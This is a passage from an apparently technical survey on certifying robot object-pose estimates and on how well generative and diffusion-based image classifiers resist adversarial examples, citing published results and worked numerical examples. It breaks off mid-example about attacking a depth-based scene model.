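A convex relaxation can supply the warning. Suppose a flat object can only turn, and all its matches are correct. Write c and s for the cosine and sine of the angle, so that c² + s² = 1. For one set of points, the sum of squared distances might be

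cost = 10.2 − 6c − 8s

The possible values of c and s lie on a circle. The relaxation also allows the values inside the circle, which don't correspond to any rotation. The disc is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and this cost has no local optima on the disc to trap a search. The lowest cost on the disc is 0.2, and since the disc includes every rotation, no rotation can cost less.

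If a search proposes an angle of zero, the cost is 4.2. The gap between this and the lower bound is 4, so a better angle may exist. If it proposes c = 0.6 and s = 0.8, an angle of about 53 degrees, the cost is 0.2 and the gap is zero. The proof that no angle does better is an identity that anyone can check by multiplying it out, using c² + s² = 1:

10.2 − 6c − 8s = 0.2 + 5[(c − 0.6)² + (s − 0.8)²]

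Squares are never negative, so the objective is never below 0.2. In optimisation, such a bound usually comes from solving a companion problem called the dual. The difference between the two problems' objective values is the duality gap.

A real pose problem has three-dimensional rotations and a yes-or-no variable for each match, which makes the relaxation much larger. The standard version for 100 matches has more than 12 million constraints. Yang and Carlone reduce this about a hundredfold by leaving out products of variables that don't appear in the objective. A relaxation can leave a gap even at the best pose. In their experiments, the gap nearly always closed with up to 60% to 90% of the matches wrong, depending on the problem, but no theorem guarantees that it will close for a new image.

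Their solver, STRIDE, starts with the answer from a fast method. If that answer is already the best, STRIDE only has to prove that it is. Otherwise, STRIDE searches for a better one. The table gives average times on a 12-core computer.

| Problem | Measurements | Starting answer was best | Starting answer was not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging measurements of one rotation | 30 | 11 s | 15 s |
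| Averaging measurements of one rotation | 100 | 99 s | 8 min |
| Aligning two sets of 3D points | 20 | 78 s | 127 s |
| Aligning two sets of 3D points | 100 | 28 min | 71 min |
| Finding a pose from points in a flat image | 20 | 3.5 min | no cases |
| Finding a pose from points in a flat image | 100 | 69 min | no cases |

Yang and Carlone acknowledge that these times are far too slow for a moving robot, though they expect faster solvers. STRIDE takes less time on smaller problems. They tested it on pictures of a satellite with 11 keypoints, two to five of which they had deliberately corrupted, and it found accurate poses and proved them optimal in under a minute. A checker needs only the solution to the dual problem to compute a valid lower bound, even if the solver stopped slightly early. For 100 pairs of 3D points, that solution is a list of about 485,000 numbers.

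The best-scoring pose can still be badly wrong. In one test, 27 of 30 measurements of a rotation were random. STRIDE closed the gap completely, yet the certified answer could be about 100 degrees from the truth. With only three good measurements, a wrong rotation that happens to fit some of the random ones can score better than the true rotation. The certificate rules out a failed search, but it can't show whether the true pose scores best.

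The method also needs an objective function built from polynomials. For 2D images, Yang and Carlone had to replace the usual error, measured in the image, with the distance from each 3D point to a line of sight. Rendered depth jumps at the edges of objects, so the method doesn't apply directly to scores like those of 3DP3 and Bayes3D. The method also doesn't check how the matches were made, whether the 3D model has the right shape, or whether β suits the sensor.

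### Proving that the pose is close to the truth

*Certifiable Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2022) starts from the set of all poses that could have produced the recorded data. The true pose is in this set, because it did produce the data. If the reported pose is also in the set, and no two poses in the set are more than a centimetre apart, then the reported pose is within a centimetre of the truth. A certificate therefore requires tests of both fit (whether the reported pose is in the set) and ambiguity (how far apart poses in the set can be).

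They build both tests into a system called C-3PO. It receives depth points from one object, already separated from the rest of the scene. A trained network locates keypoints, such as points on a mug's handle. A corrector then shifts the keypoints to make the object's 3D model fit the depth points better, and the system calculates a pose from the corrected keypoints.

The pose passes the fit test if every recorded point lies within a set tolerance of the model's surface. The test uses the worst point instead of an average, so the pose fails if even a small patch of points is outside the tolerance, however many others fit. The test doesn't require a recorded point near every part of the model, since the camera can't see the object's far side.

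For the ambiguity test, an engineer chooses groups of keypoints that determine the pose when they are in view. The pose passes if every keypoint in at least one group has a depth point close to it. For a mug, a suitable group includes points on the handle. If the handle is hidden, the depth points may fit the model perfectly at many angles, but none of them lie near the handle's keypoints, so C-3PO does not certify the pose.

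Talak and colleagues prove that a pose that passes both tests is close to the truth, given a correct 3D model, noise below a fixed limit and suitable groups of keypoints. If the noise never exceeds 3 millimetres, the fit tolerance is 7 millimetres and the keypoint tolerance is 5 millimetres, every point on the estimated surface is within about 10 millimetres of the true surface, and vice versa. For this bound to hold, the keypoint groups must determine the pose even when the keypoints are up to 18 millimetres from the visible surface (7 + 5 + 2 × 3).

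The theorem uses the distance between surfaces, so a pose that differs from the true one only by a symmetry of the object's shape isn't an error. A cracker box estimated back to front counts as correct, which is fine for avoiding a collision but not for reading the label.

The limit on noise is more troublesome, because Gaussian noise has no maximum. If an object covers 1,000 pixels and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.3 millimetres, there is a 91% chance that at least one error exceeds 10 millimetres. A limit of 16.5 millimetres would fail in about one image in 1,700. The fit tolerance must be at least as large as the limit, or the test could reject the true pose. With a 16.5-millimetre limit, the guaranteed error therefore grows to 33 millimetres or more. Depth cameras also produce stray readings at edges, which can exceed even the 16.5-millimetre limit.

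The keypoint groups are another weak point. Talak and colleagues say it is hard to prove that a group always determines the pose, so they choose the groups by hand. So for real objects, one condition of the theorem is supported by experiments but unproved. The table shows the three objects for which ambiguity mattered most.

| Object | Correct, all poses | Passed fit test | Correct among those | Passed both tests | Correct among those |
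|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 78% | 100% | 78% | 32% | 100% |
| Mug | 68% | 82% | 83% | 22% | 100% |
| Cracker box | 68% | 98% | 69% | 42% | 100% |

For the cap, the fit test alone passed every pose, including the 22% that were wrong, because a cap with its visor hidden fits the data at many angles. Adding the ambiguity test rejected all the wrong poses, but also many correct ones. For the mug, C-3PO got 68% of the poses right but certified only 22%.

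The percentages are consistent with a test of 50 images per object, which would mean 48 certified poses in all, all of them correct. A system whose certified poses were wrong 6% of the time would still get all 48 right about one time in 20. A pose counted as correct if its average error was below 2 centimetres for the cracker box, or below 5% of the object's size for the other two. The theorem limits the largest error rather than the average, so these figures don't test its bound directly.

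Because the fit test needs no labels, C-3PO can also use it to train itself. It starts with a keypoint network trained on simulated data and runs it on unlabelled depth images. After each batch, it updates the network using only the poses that pass. As the network improves, more poses pass. For a real mustard bottle, the simulation-trained network got none of its poses within 2 centimetres, even after a standard refinement. Adding the corrector raised the share to 40%, and self-training raised it to 100%. For the cracker box, self-training reached 68%, while a network trained with correct labels reached 98%. One likely reason for the gap is that the training loop doesn't use the ambiguity test, so it can learn from wrong poses that happen to fit.

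The fit test can also reject the wrong kind of object. Talak and colleagues ran versions of C-3PO built for a table, a chair, a bottle, a laptop and a skateboard on one another's objects, and none of the resulting poses passed. These shapes are very different, though, and a jug whose visible side matches a mug to within the tolerance would still pass as a mug.

The two tests don't depend on how the system found the pose, so an engineer with a 3D model and suitable keypoints could apply them to a pose from any trained estimator. But the tests wouldn't detect a consistent sensor error. If a depth camera reads 1% too far, a mug at 1 metre appears 1 centimetre farther away, and its points still fit the mug model almost perfectly.

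### Checking the calculated probabilities

When a program reports 60% for a cup and 40% for a mug, those probabilities depend on every possible scene, so testing one pose can't verify them. Metropolis-Hastings and other Markov chain methods are guaranteed to sample in the right proportions only as running time goes to infinity, so the proportions may still be badly wrong when the program stops.

Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, illustrate this with a lost pedestrian. The pedestrian starts at a random distance of up to 3 kilometres from home and repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 kilometre in a random direction along the road until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 kilometres, with a typical error of 0.1 kilometres. The task is to infer where the walk began. They ran two standard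 methods, importance sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and got clearly different answers. A user with only the two sets of samples couldn't tell which to believe.

Their tool, GuBPI, calculates limits that the true posterior can't cross. Suppose a cup could be anywhere along a metre-long shelf, with every position equally likely beforehand, and the likelihood of the observation is proportional to the cup's distance from the left end. The exact probability that the cup is in the right half is 75%. A program can bound this probability by cutting the shelf into four intervals and finding the lowest and highest likelihood in each:

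- Right half, total weight: at least 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.3125, at most 0.25 × (0.75 + 1) = 0.4375
- Left half, total weight: at least 0.25 × (0 + 0.25) = 0.0625, at most 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.1875

The probability is therefore at least 0.3125/(0.3125 + 0.1875), or 62.5%, and at most 0.4375/(0.4375 + 0.0625), or 87.5%. Eight intervals narrow the range to 69–81%. GuBPI computes such limits for whole programs by replacing each random number with an interval and carrying the intervals through the calculation. Beutner and colleagues prove that the true answer always lies between the limits, and that under mild conditions the limits can be made as tight as desired.

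For the pedestrian example, GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds, which proved that the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples were wrong. The importance samples stayed within the bounds, so they may be right. GuBPI also gave useful bounds for a posterior with two separate peaks, where Markov chain methods usually find only one. Inverse graphics often has posteriors like this, for instance when a mug fits the data both upright and upside down.

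The computation required grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Dividing each of the six numbers in a pose into 64 intervals gives about 69 billion combinations. A renderer would make this worse, because over a wide interval of poses a pixel might show either the mug or the wall, so the limits on the likelihood would be very loose. Beutner and colleagues recommend GuBPI mainly for testing inference software on small programs.

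Even a guaranteed bound depends on correct software. On several standard problems, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those from an earlier tool that was also supposed to give guaranteed bounds. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI's.

For larger models, a statistical test is more practical. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced one that works with any method that produces posterior samples. Applied to a mug on a table, it would go like this:

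1. Draw a mug position from the prior and render a noisy depth map of it.
2. Run the inference program on the depth map and collect 99 sampled positions.
3. Count how many of the 99 lie to the left of the true position.
4. Repeat with new positions, perhaps a thousand times.

If the program samples from the right posterior, the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. An overconfident program gives too many counts near 0 and 99, because the true position often falls outside its narrow cluster of samples. A thousand repetitions take about 17 minutes for a system that takes one second per image, but can take days for a slow Markov chain. Beutner and colleagues compared how long each method took to diagnose faulty Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results.

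| Program | Guaranteed bounds | Simulation-based calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked posterior, one dimension | 39 s | 1 hour |
| Two-peaked posterior, two dimensions | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Lost pedestrian | 1.5 hours | over 300 hours |

The 300 hours is an estimate. A 32-hour run was inconclusive because successive samples were too similar. The first two rows show how quickly guaranteed bounds lose their advantage as a model gains dimensions.

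A program can also pass simulation-based calibration and still be useless. If it ignored the depth map and returned random draws from the prior, the true position would be another draw from the prior, and every count would be equally likely. The tester can catch this by also ranking a quantity that depends on the depth map, such as the likelihood. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) makes the general point in its subtitle, "the choice of test quantities shapes sensitivity". It also notes that the test measures miscalibration but doesn't correct it. Some researchers apply the test to neural networks that approximate a posterior, not just to programs that search by rendering.

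The test checks inference on average over scenes drawn from the prior, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on this average. A fault that affects one scene in 10,000 will probably not appear in a thousand trials, even if the robot is facing that scene. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a version that tests whether inference works given the observed data. The paper demonstrates it on three models, including a neuroscience model whose posterior comes from neural networks, but none is a vision system.

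Guaranteed bounds and these calibration tests assume the program's model is correct. If the prior overstates how common mugs are, or the renderer uses the wrong shape, the program can compute its posterior exactly and still mislead the robot.

### Sets that contain the true pose at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction bases its guarantee on examples with known answers, so it doesn't need a correct model of the noise. An engineer sets aside some labelled examples, called the calibration set, and measures the system's error on each. The largest errors determine how wide a margin to leave around a new answer.

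*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) applies the method to a trained keypoint detector. For each keypoint, the network gives every pixel a probability of being the keypoint's location. If the most probable pixel has probability p and lies d pixels from the true keypoint, the error score is p × d, so a miss of the same distance scores higher when the network gave that pixel a higher probability. An image's score is the highest score among its keypoints.

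Suppose the engineer has 200 calibration images and accepts a 10% failure rate, so the threshold is the 20th largest score. If the new image is drawn the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. Twenty of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of exceeding it is 20/201, or just under 10%.

The threshold gives each keypoint in a new image a circle that should contain its true position. With a threshold of 2, a keypoint whose best pixel has probability 0.5 gets a radius of 4 pixels, and one whose best pixel has probability 0.05 gets a radius of 40. All the true keypoints are inside their circles at least 90% of the time. Yang and Pavone then collect every pose that would put all the object's keypoints inside their circles. This set contains the true pose whenever the circles contain the true keypoints, so it has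 the same 90% guarantee.

A robot also needs a measure of how large the set is. Yang and Pavone sample poses from the set to find an average pose, then use convex relaxation to calculate an upper bound on how far any pose in the set can be from that average. On LineMOD Occlusion, a set of images of partly hidden objects, the pose sets contained the true pose at the guaranteed rate. Whenever a set contained the true pose, the bound was larger than the average pose's actual error, and often close to it. The average poses were about as accurate as those of comparable estimators, or better.

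But when the circles were large, the limit on the rotation error could reach 180 degrees, so the object might be facing any direction. The guarantee still holds when a poor detector produces such large sets, because a set of all possible orientations contains the right one.

The 90% is an average over images and over possible calibration sets. For a particular calibration set of 200 images, the true success rate will usually be between 86% and 94%. The rate can also vary between kinds of image. If 80% of images are easy and have a 98% success rate, the overall rate can be 90% even though the rate on hard images is only 58%. A robot that mostly sees hard images would then fail much more than 10% of the time.

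The examples must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive video frames usually break this condition because they resemble one another, and moving to a darker warehouse would break it too. Yang and Pavone argue that the way LineMOD Occlusion was collected makes the condition easy to satisfy. Going from keypoints to poses also relies on the camera's calibration and the keypoints' positions on the 3D model.

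A low failure rate requires many labelled images. The engineer needs at least 999 for a failure rate of one in a thousand, and nearly a million for one in a million. With fewer, the method can only return a set that includes everything.

Conformal prediction doesn't require a renderer, so trained networks can have this guarantee too. An engineer could also apply it to an explicit scorer. The error score would be how far, in nats, the true scene's log score falls below the reported scene's, and the reported set would contain every scene whose shortfall is within the threshold. This would compensate for an overconfident likelihood, since the threshold would come from measured cases. Listing every scene in the set would be as hard as the searches that the other certificates require.

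### From one object to a whole scene

These guarantees are weaker or harder to obtain for a scene with several objects. If a robot has a separate 90% set for each of five objects, the only general guarantee is that all five contain the truth at least 50% of the time, because the five 10% failure rates may add up. To guarantee 90% for the whole scene this way, each object needs a 98% set, which will usually be larger. C-3PO's tests don't lose reliability in the same way, but they often won't produce a certificate. At the rates in its experiments, a scene with a cap, a mug and a cracker box would have all three poses certified about 3% of the time, if the results were independent.

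C-3PO also needs the points from each object separated in advance, and a few points from a neighbouring box can make a correct mug pose fail. That error is safe, but discarding points that don't look like a mug is more dangerous, because it could remove the evidence that the object is really a jug. A certificate for the whole scene would have to cover the separation step too.

Computing time is a more basic limit on both the proofs of optimality and the guaranteed posterior bounds. Yang and Carlone note that reconstructing a scene from many photographs can involve hundreds of camera poses and hundreds of thousands of points, too many for current relaxations. GuBPI took four hours to bound a posterior with only two dimensions.

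For now, the strongest results are for a single object with a known 3D model, seen by a calibrated sensor. A robot could use them to check a familiar mug's pose before closing its gripper. They give no assurance about unlisted objects, so certifying the pose of every listed object on the table wouldn't show that the gripper's path is clear.

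## Do systems that score by generating images resist the inputs that fool classifiers?

So far, the errors in the recordings have been accidental, but an attacker can choose them. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained network mislabels it. Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable because training controls their answers only on images like the training examples, and an attacker can look for mistakes among other images.

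A system that scores by generating images might be harder to fool. To pass off a mug as a cup, an attacker would need an image that could plausibly have come from a cup, which should take a large, visible change such as removing the handle. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the generative approach "has often been postulated as being more robust" than the discriminative one.

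Most tests of this idea use learned image generators, and an attacker can exploit any error in what they have learned. An explicit scene model such as 3DP3 has different weaknesses, so results for one kind of system may not hold for the other.

### Comparing the classes one by one

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier for handwritten digits that they call Analysis by Synthesis, or ABS. It has ten generators, one for each digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to draw images from a short list of numbers, z. Given an image x, ABS looks for the z that makes each generator's drawing most like it, and gives digit c the score

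score_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

Here G_c(z) is the drawing, and ‖ ‖ is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The penalty is larger for unusual values of z, so it works like a prior. ABS then turns the ten scores into probabilities with a version of Bayes' rule. If no digit fits well, a small added constant makes the probabilities nearly equal, so ABS doesn't confidently report the least bad digit.

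A variational autoencoder normally includes a second network that guesses z directly from the image. Schott and colleagues use this network only in training, because an attacker could fool it too. At test time, ABS tries 8,000 random values of z for each digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

This way of scoring limits what a small change can do. Leaving out the penalty for simplicity, let D_c be the distance from the image to the closest picture that the generator for digit c can draw. The digit with the smallest D wins. If an attacker moves the image by a distance ε, no D can rise or fall by more than ε, so the true digit y still beats digit c as long as

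ε < (D_c − D_y) / 2

If the closest 7 is 4 units from the image and the closest 1 is 6 units away, no change to the image smaller than 1 unit can switch its classification from 7 to 1.

However, the guarantee depends on the search. If the generator could have drawn a 1 only 5 units away and the search missed it, the true limit would be half a unit. Schott and colleagues assume that their search found the closest picture for every digit. They have some grounds for this, since z is short and repeated runs gave nearly the same limits, but STRIDE's proofs of optimality don't rely on such an assumption.

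The average guaranteed distance was 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method, on a scale where each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.69 spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels changes each pixel by about 2.5% of the brightness range.

### Handwritten digits

A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size can fool the classifier, but a failed attack doesn't show that no such change exists. Schott and colleagues therefore ran many kinds of attack, including one they designed against ABS, and kept the most effective one for each image. The table gives the share of digits that each model still labelled correctly when attacks were limited to an L2 distance of 1.5, a change of at most 0.3 to any pixel, or a change of any size to at most 12 pixels.

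| Model | No attack | L2 distance up to 1.5 | Each pixel up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest stored example | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

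Adversarial training, the best defence of the time, adds attacked images to the training set. It did best on the kind of attack it had trained on, small changes to every pixel, but failed completely when the attacker could change a few pixels freely. ABS had not trained on any attack and did well under two of the three limits. The remaining limit lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by up to 0.3, which can move the image an L2 distance of 8.4, far more than ABS can tolerate. This helps explain why its accuracy there was only 8%.

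Rounding every pixel to black or white before scoring raised that 8% to 77%. It also raised the ordinary network from 0% to 64%. Much of this protection therefore comes from MNIST's images being nearly black and white already. Even simply finding the nearest stored example beat adversarial training on L2 distance, so some of ABS's robustness may come from comparing whole images pixel by pixel, which is easy when the images are small, centred digits.

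The altered images are better evidence for the hypothesis. The smallest changes that fooled ABS often produced an image halfway between two digits, which a person might also misread. When Schott and colleagues adjusted random noise to get a confident answer, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks gave over 90% confidence to unrecognisable pictures, but ABS did not.

ABS's developers acknowledge that it may have an unfair advantage, because many attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's output and ABS's internal search hides that gradient. They estimated the gradient numerically and also used attacks that don't need it, but better attacks might still exist.

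A classifier can be too stable as well as too sensitive, so a guarantee that its answer won't change within a certain distance of an image doesn't make that answer correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes attacks on MNIST classifiers that have such guarantees. The attacks stay within the guaranteed distance but change the digit enough that people give it a different label, while the classifier keeps its old answer.

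### From digits to photographs

In a preliminary test, ABS classified only 54% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly, before any attack. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested a version of Glow, the generative model that gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it had trained on. They trained this version to model each class separately and added a detector that rejected images with a low likelihood, so an attacker had to get past both the classifier and the detector.

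When trained for likelihood alone, the model classified 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A photograph's log-likelihood runs to thousands of nats, and knowing which of ten classes it belongs to improves it by at most 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 10), so this training does little to make the network use the label. Adding a classification term to the training objective raised the accuracy to 84%.

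One of Fetaya and colleagues' attacks never succeeded on MNIST within an L2 distance of 1.5, but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image within a distance of 0.13. Spread evenly over the image, a change that small alters each colour value by less than one of its 255 brightness steps. Another attack of the same size got past the CIFAR-10 model and its detector only 3% to 6% of the time. If they had tried only the second attack, they might have concluded that the model was robust.

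To find out why, they gradually blended pairs of images from different classes. A good generative model should give the half-and-half images a low likelihood. On MNIST the model did, and every blend passed the detector in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend from all 1,179 pairs passed, although the same detector rejected about a fifth of real photographs. On average, the model gave the blends a slightly higher likelihood than the real images. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without passing through images that the model scored as unlikely.

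Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the cause was variation unrelated to the class. You can predict most of a digit's pixels once you know it is a 7, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't tell you its pose, position or surroundings. They tested this by putting MNIST digits on backgrounds cut from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it now gave blends of different digits a high likelihood, as it had with blends of photographs.

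A depth renderer avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to predict fur or foliage. But a small unmodelled error at every pixel can still outweigh the evidence about what an object is, as the scoring of the warped table showed.

Fetaya and colleagues also proved that even a nearly perfect generative model can be easy to attack. Their counterexample relies on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, if a ball is surrounded by a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, the shell has about 19 trillion times the ball's volume.

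Suppose that 0.1% of class A lies in the inner ball and the rest in the shell around it. One in a million examples of class B also lies in the inner ball, and the others are far away. If the classes are equally common, anything in the inner ball is 1,000 times as likely to be an A as a B. Suppose also that a model has the correct distribution for B but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell. Its average log-likelihood is only about 0.01 nats below the best possible. But it puts almost none of A's probability in the inner ball, so it rates anything there as about 19 million times as likely to be a B as an A. An attacker can take nearly any example of A, move it inward by at most 1% of the radius, and the model will classify it as a B. The likelihood rises along the way, so the detector won't flag it.

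This argument is about probability distributions and doesn't depend on how the model was built, so it also rules out a general guarantee for explicit scene models. The distributions for mugs and cups may not have this structure, though.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models generate images much better than the models that Schott and Fetaya used. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To use one as a classifier, a program adds random noise to the image, gives the network a class label, and measures how well it estimates the noise. The estimate should be most accurate with the right label. With equally common classes, the program calculates

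P(class | image) ∝ exp(−average weighted error with that class label)

The average error stands in for the likelihood, which is too hard to compute exactly.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested this on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also tried cleaning each image first, using five small changes to raise its overall likelihood without a class label. The table compares their systems with two adversarially trained networks and JEM, an earlier generative classifier. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 (about 3% of the range), change the whole image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5, or bend it slightly.

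| Method | No attack | Each value up to 8/255 | L2 distance up to 0.5 | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on small changes to every value | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training on L2 distance | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Cleaning, then an ordinary network | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
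| Cleaning, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

The combined system did much better than adversarial training against kinds of attack the network hadn't trained on. Under the 8/255 limit, it beat the best adversarially trained network by 4.8 points, or about 24 images. But under that limit the diffusion classifier alone scored only 35.9%, while cleaning the image and giving it to an ordinary network scored 71.7%. So most of the protection against this attack came from the cleaning, and classification by generation added four points.

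The results for bending are hard to interpret because the diffusion classifier's accuracy was the same with and without the attack. The classifier may be immune, or the attack may have been badly suited to it.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would be 100% accurate under both distance limits. However, their ideal model had perfectly fitted the test images as well as the training images. It labels an altered picture by comparing it with stored examples, including the unaltered original, so its success is weak evidence of how well a model would do on pictures it had never seen.

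Computing the exact gradient through all five cleaning steps needed too much memory, so they used an approximation, which could have weakened the attack. To check this, they computed both gradients with only one cleaning step. Accuracy was almost the same, at 69.5% with the exact gradient and 69.9% with the approximation. The 75.7% figure still depends on the approximation being as good for five steps as for one.

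Diffusion purification, a related defence, has proved weaker than first reported, which is a reason for caution. It uses a diffusion model to clean the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Its best-known version, DiffPure, had a reported accuracy of 71.3% under the 8/255 limit, but Chen and colleagues lowered this to 44.5% with a more exact attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found that DiffPure and another purifier did worse than their developers had claimed, and *DiffBreak* (2024) is about breaking such defences with attacks adapted to them. Part of the difficulty, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), is that the purifiers' randomness and the computation needed for full gradients can hide weaknesses from an attacker who tests them carelessly.

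These attacks target purification followed by an ordinary classifier, so they don't directly show that the diffusion classifier is vulnerable. But the diffusion classifier also has a cleaning step, which is a form of purification and accounts for most of its advantage under the 8/255 limit.

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, remains the standard defence. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), all the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers under attack, rely on it. Diffusion models can also help with adversarial training by supplying synthetic training images and internal features for the classifier to imitate. Engineers can train a generative classifier this way too. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) found that this worked about as well as adversarial training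 of an ordinary classifier for attacks up to the size used in training, and much better for larger ones.

### Certified diffusion classifiers

A certificate guarantees that no attack, however strong, can change a classifier's answer if it alters the image by less than a stated distance. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. The proof alone gives an average certified L2 distance of 0.156 on CIFAR-10, which is less than one brightness step per colour value if spread evenly across the image.

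To do better, they used randomised smoothing. The program adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class gets at most p_B, then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The program estimates the shares from a finite number of votes, so the certificate has a small, chosen chance of being wrong.

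An ordinary diffusion classifier expects clean images, so Chen and colleagues derived a version that can score noisy ones. It correctly labelled and certified 82.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75, about four to six points above the previous best.

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee with any classifier, so the generator accounts only for those few points. The distances are also small. An attacker who changes every colour value by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.7, well beyond the largest of the three.

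### Changes that nobody designed

Most failures of perception don't involve an attacker. A network that relies on a shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass around them, can fail when the surroundings change. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests whether generative classifiers avoid this mistake, as Geirhos's argument for generation suggests they should. It compares diffusion models with ordinary classifiers on images, and makes a similar comparison on text. The generative classifiers did better under realistic changes in conditions, and the engineers didn't need to know beforehand which shortcuts to guard against.

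The advantage may depend on the type of generator. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) built a classifier from an autoregressive model, which converts an image into a sequence of tokens and predicts them from coarse to fine. They did not find the robustness to changed conditions that others had reported for diffusion classifiers. Barely visible noise changed 69% of the tokens, which also changed the likelihood. Averaging over several noisy copies of the image improved accuracy.

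They tried another generator to reduce computation. A generative classifier has to test every class, and one diffusion classifier they describe tests each class 25 times, then the best five another 250 times each. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this takes about 26,000 runs of the network per image. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, their classifier came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 1/89 of the computation.

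Neural mesh models are closer to inverse graphics. Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille introduced them in *NeMo* (2021) to estimate the poses of objects that are partly hidden or seen from unfamiliar angles. The model is a rough 3D mesh that carries learned features in place of colours. A network extracts the same kind of features from the photograph. The program then renders the mesh's features and uses gradient descent to find the pose where they best match the photograph's. *NeMo* reports that standard networks were unreliable under occlusion and in unseen poses, and that its method was much more robust.

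This is evidence that explicit geometry can help when the training images don't cover a situation, but not that the program resists attack. The program compares only features, never raw pixels, so an attacker who can fool the feature network can change what the mesh has to match. 3DNEL's colour score has the same weakness.

Le, Sountsov and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Inverse Graphics via Probabilistic Inference*, deal with rain, snow and fog by inferring the corruption together with the 3D scene from a single image. Their system represents the scene as a neural radiance field with a learned prior, and the corruption as a second radiance field. The prior on the second field is deliberately vague, so nobody has to list the possible kinds of weather in advance.

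Like the sphere fitted to photographs of a bulldozer, the second field could reproduce the whole image by itself. Le and colleagues estimate a whole posterior instead of searching for the single best fit. This choice probably matters because estimating the posterior penalises such flexibility. They report that their system, trained only on clean data, outperformed both trained depth estimators and radiance-field methods that return only one answer.

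The system is a mixed case, since its scenes are three-dimensional but its knowledge of them comes from a trained network. Weather also differs from an attack, because snow isn't placed to distort the posterior as much as possible. An attacker who knew the learned prior could look for a change that the system would explain as part of the scene.

### Deceiving an explicit scene model

The distance argument for ABS applies to any system that scores a fixed set of possible pictures by squared error, including one that draws them with a graphics program. Suppose a depth camera records a mug whose handle covers 300 pixels, and a wall stands one metre behind the handle. The program compares only two hypotheses, the mug and a handleless cup, with equal priors and no other differences between their renderings. The renderings are √300 ≈ 17.3 metres apart in L2 distance. Without noise, an attacker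 has to move the recording at least half that far to make the program report a cup, such as by shifting all 300 handle readings half a metre towards the wall.

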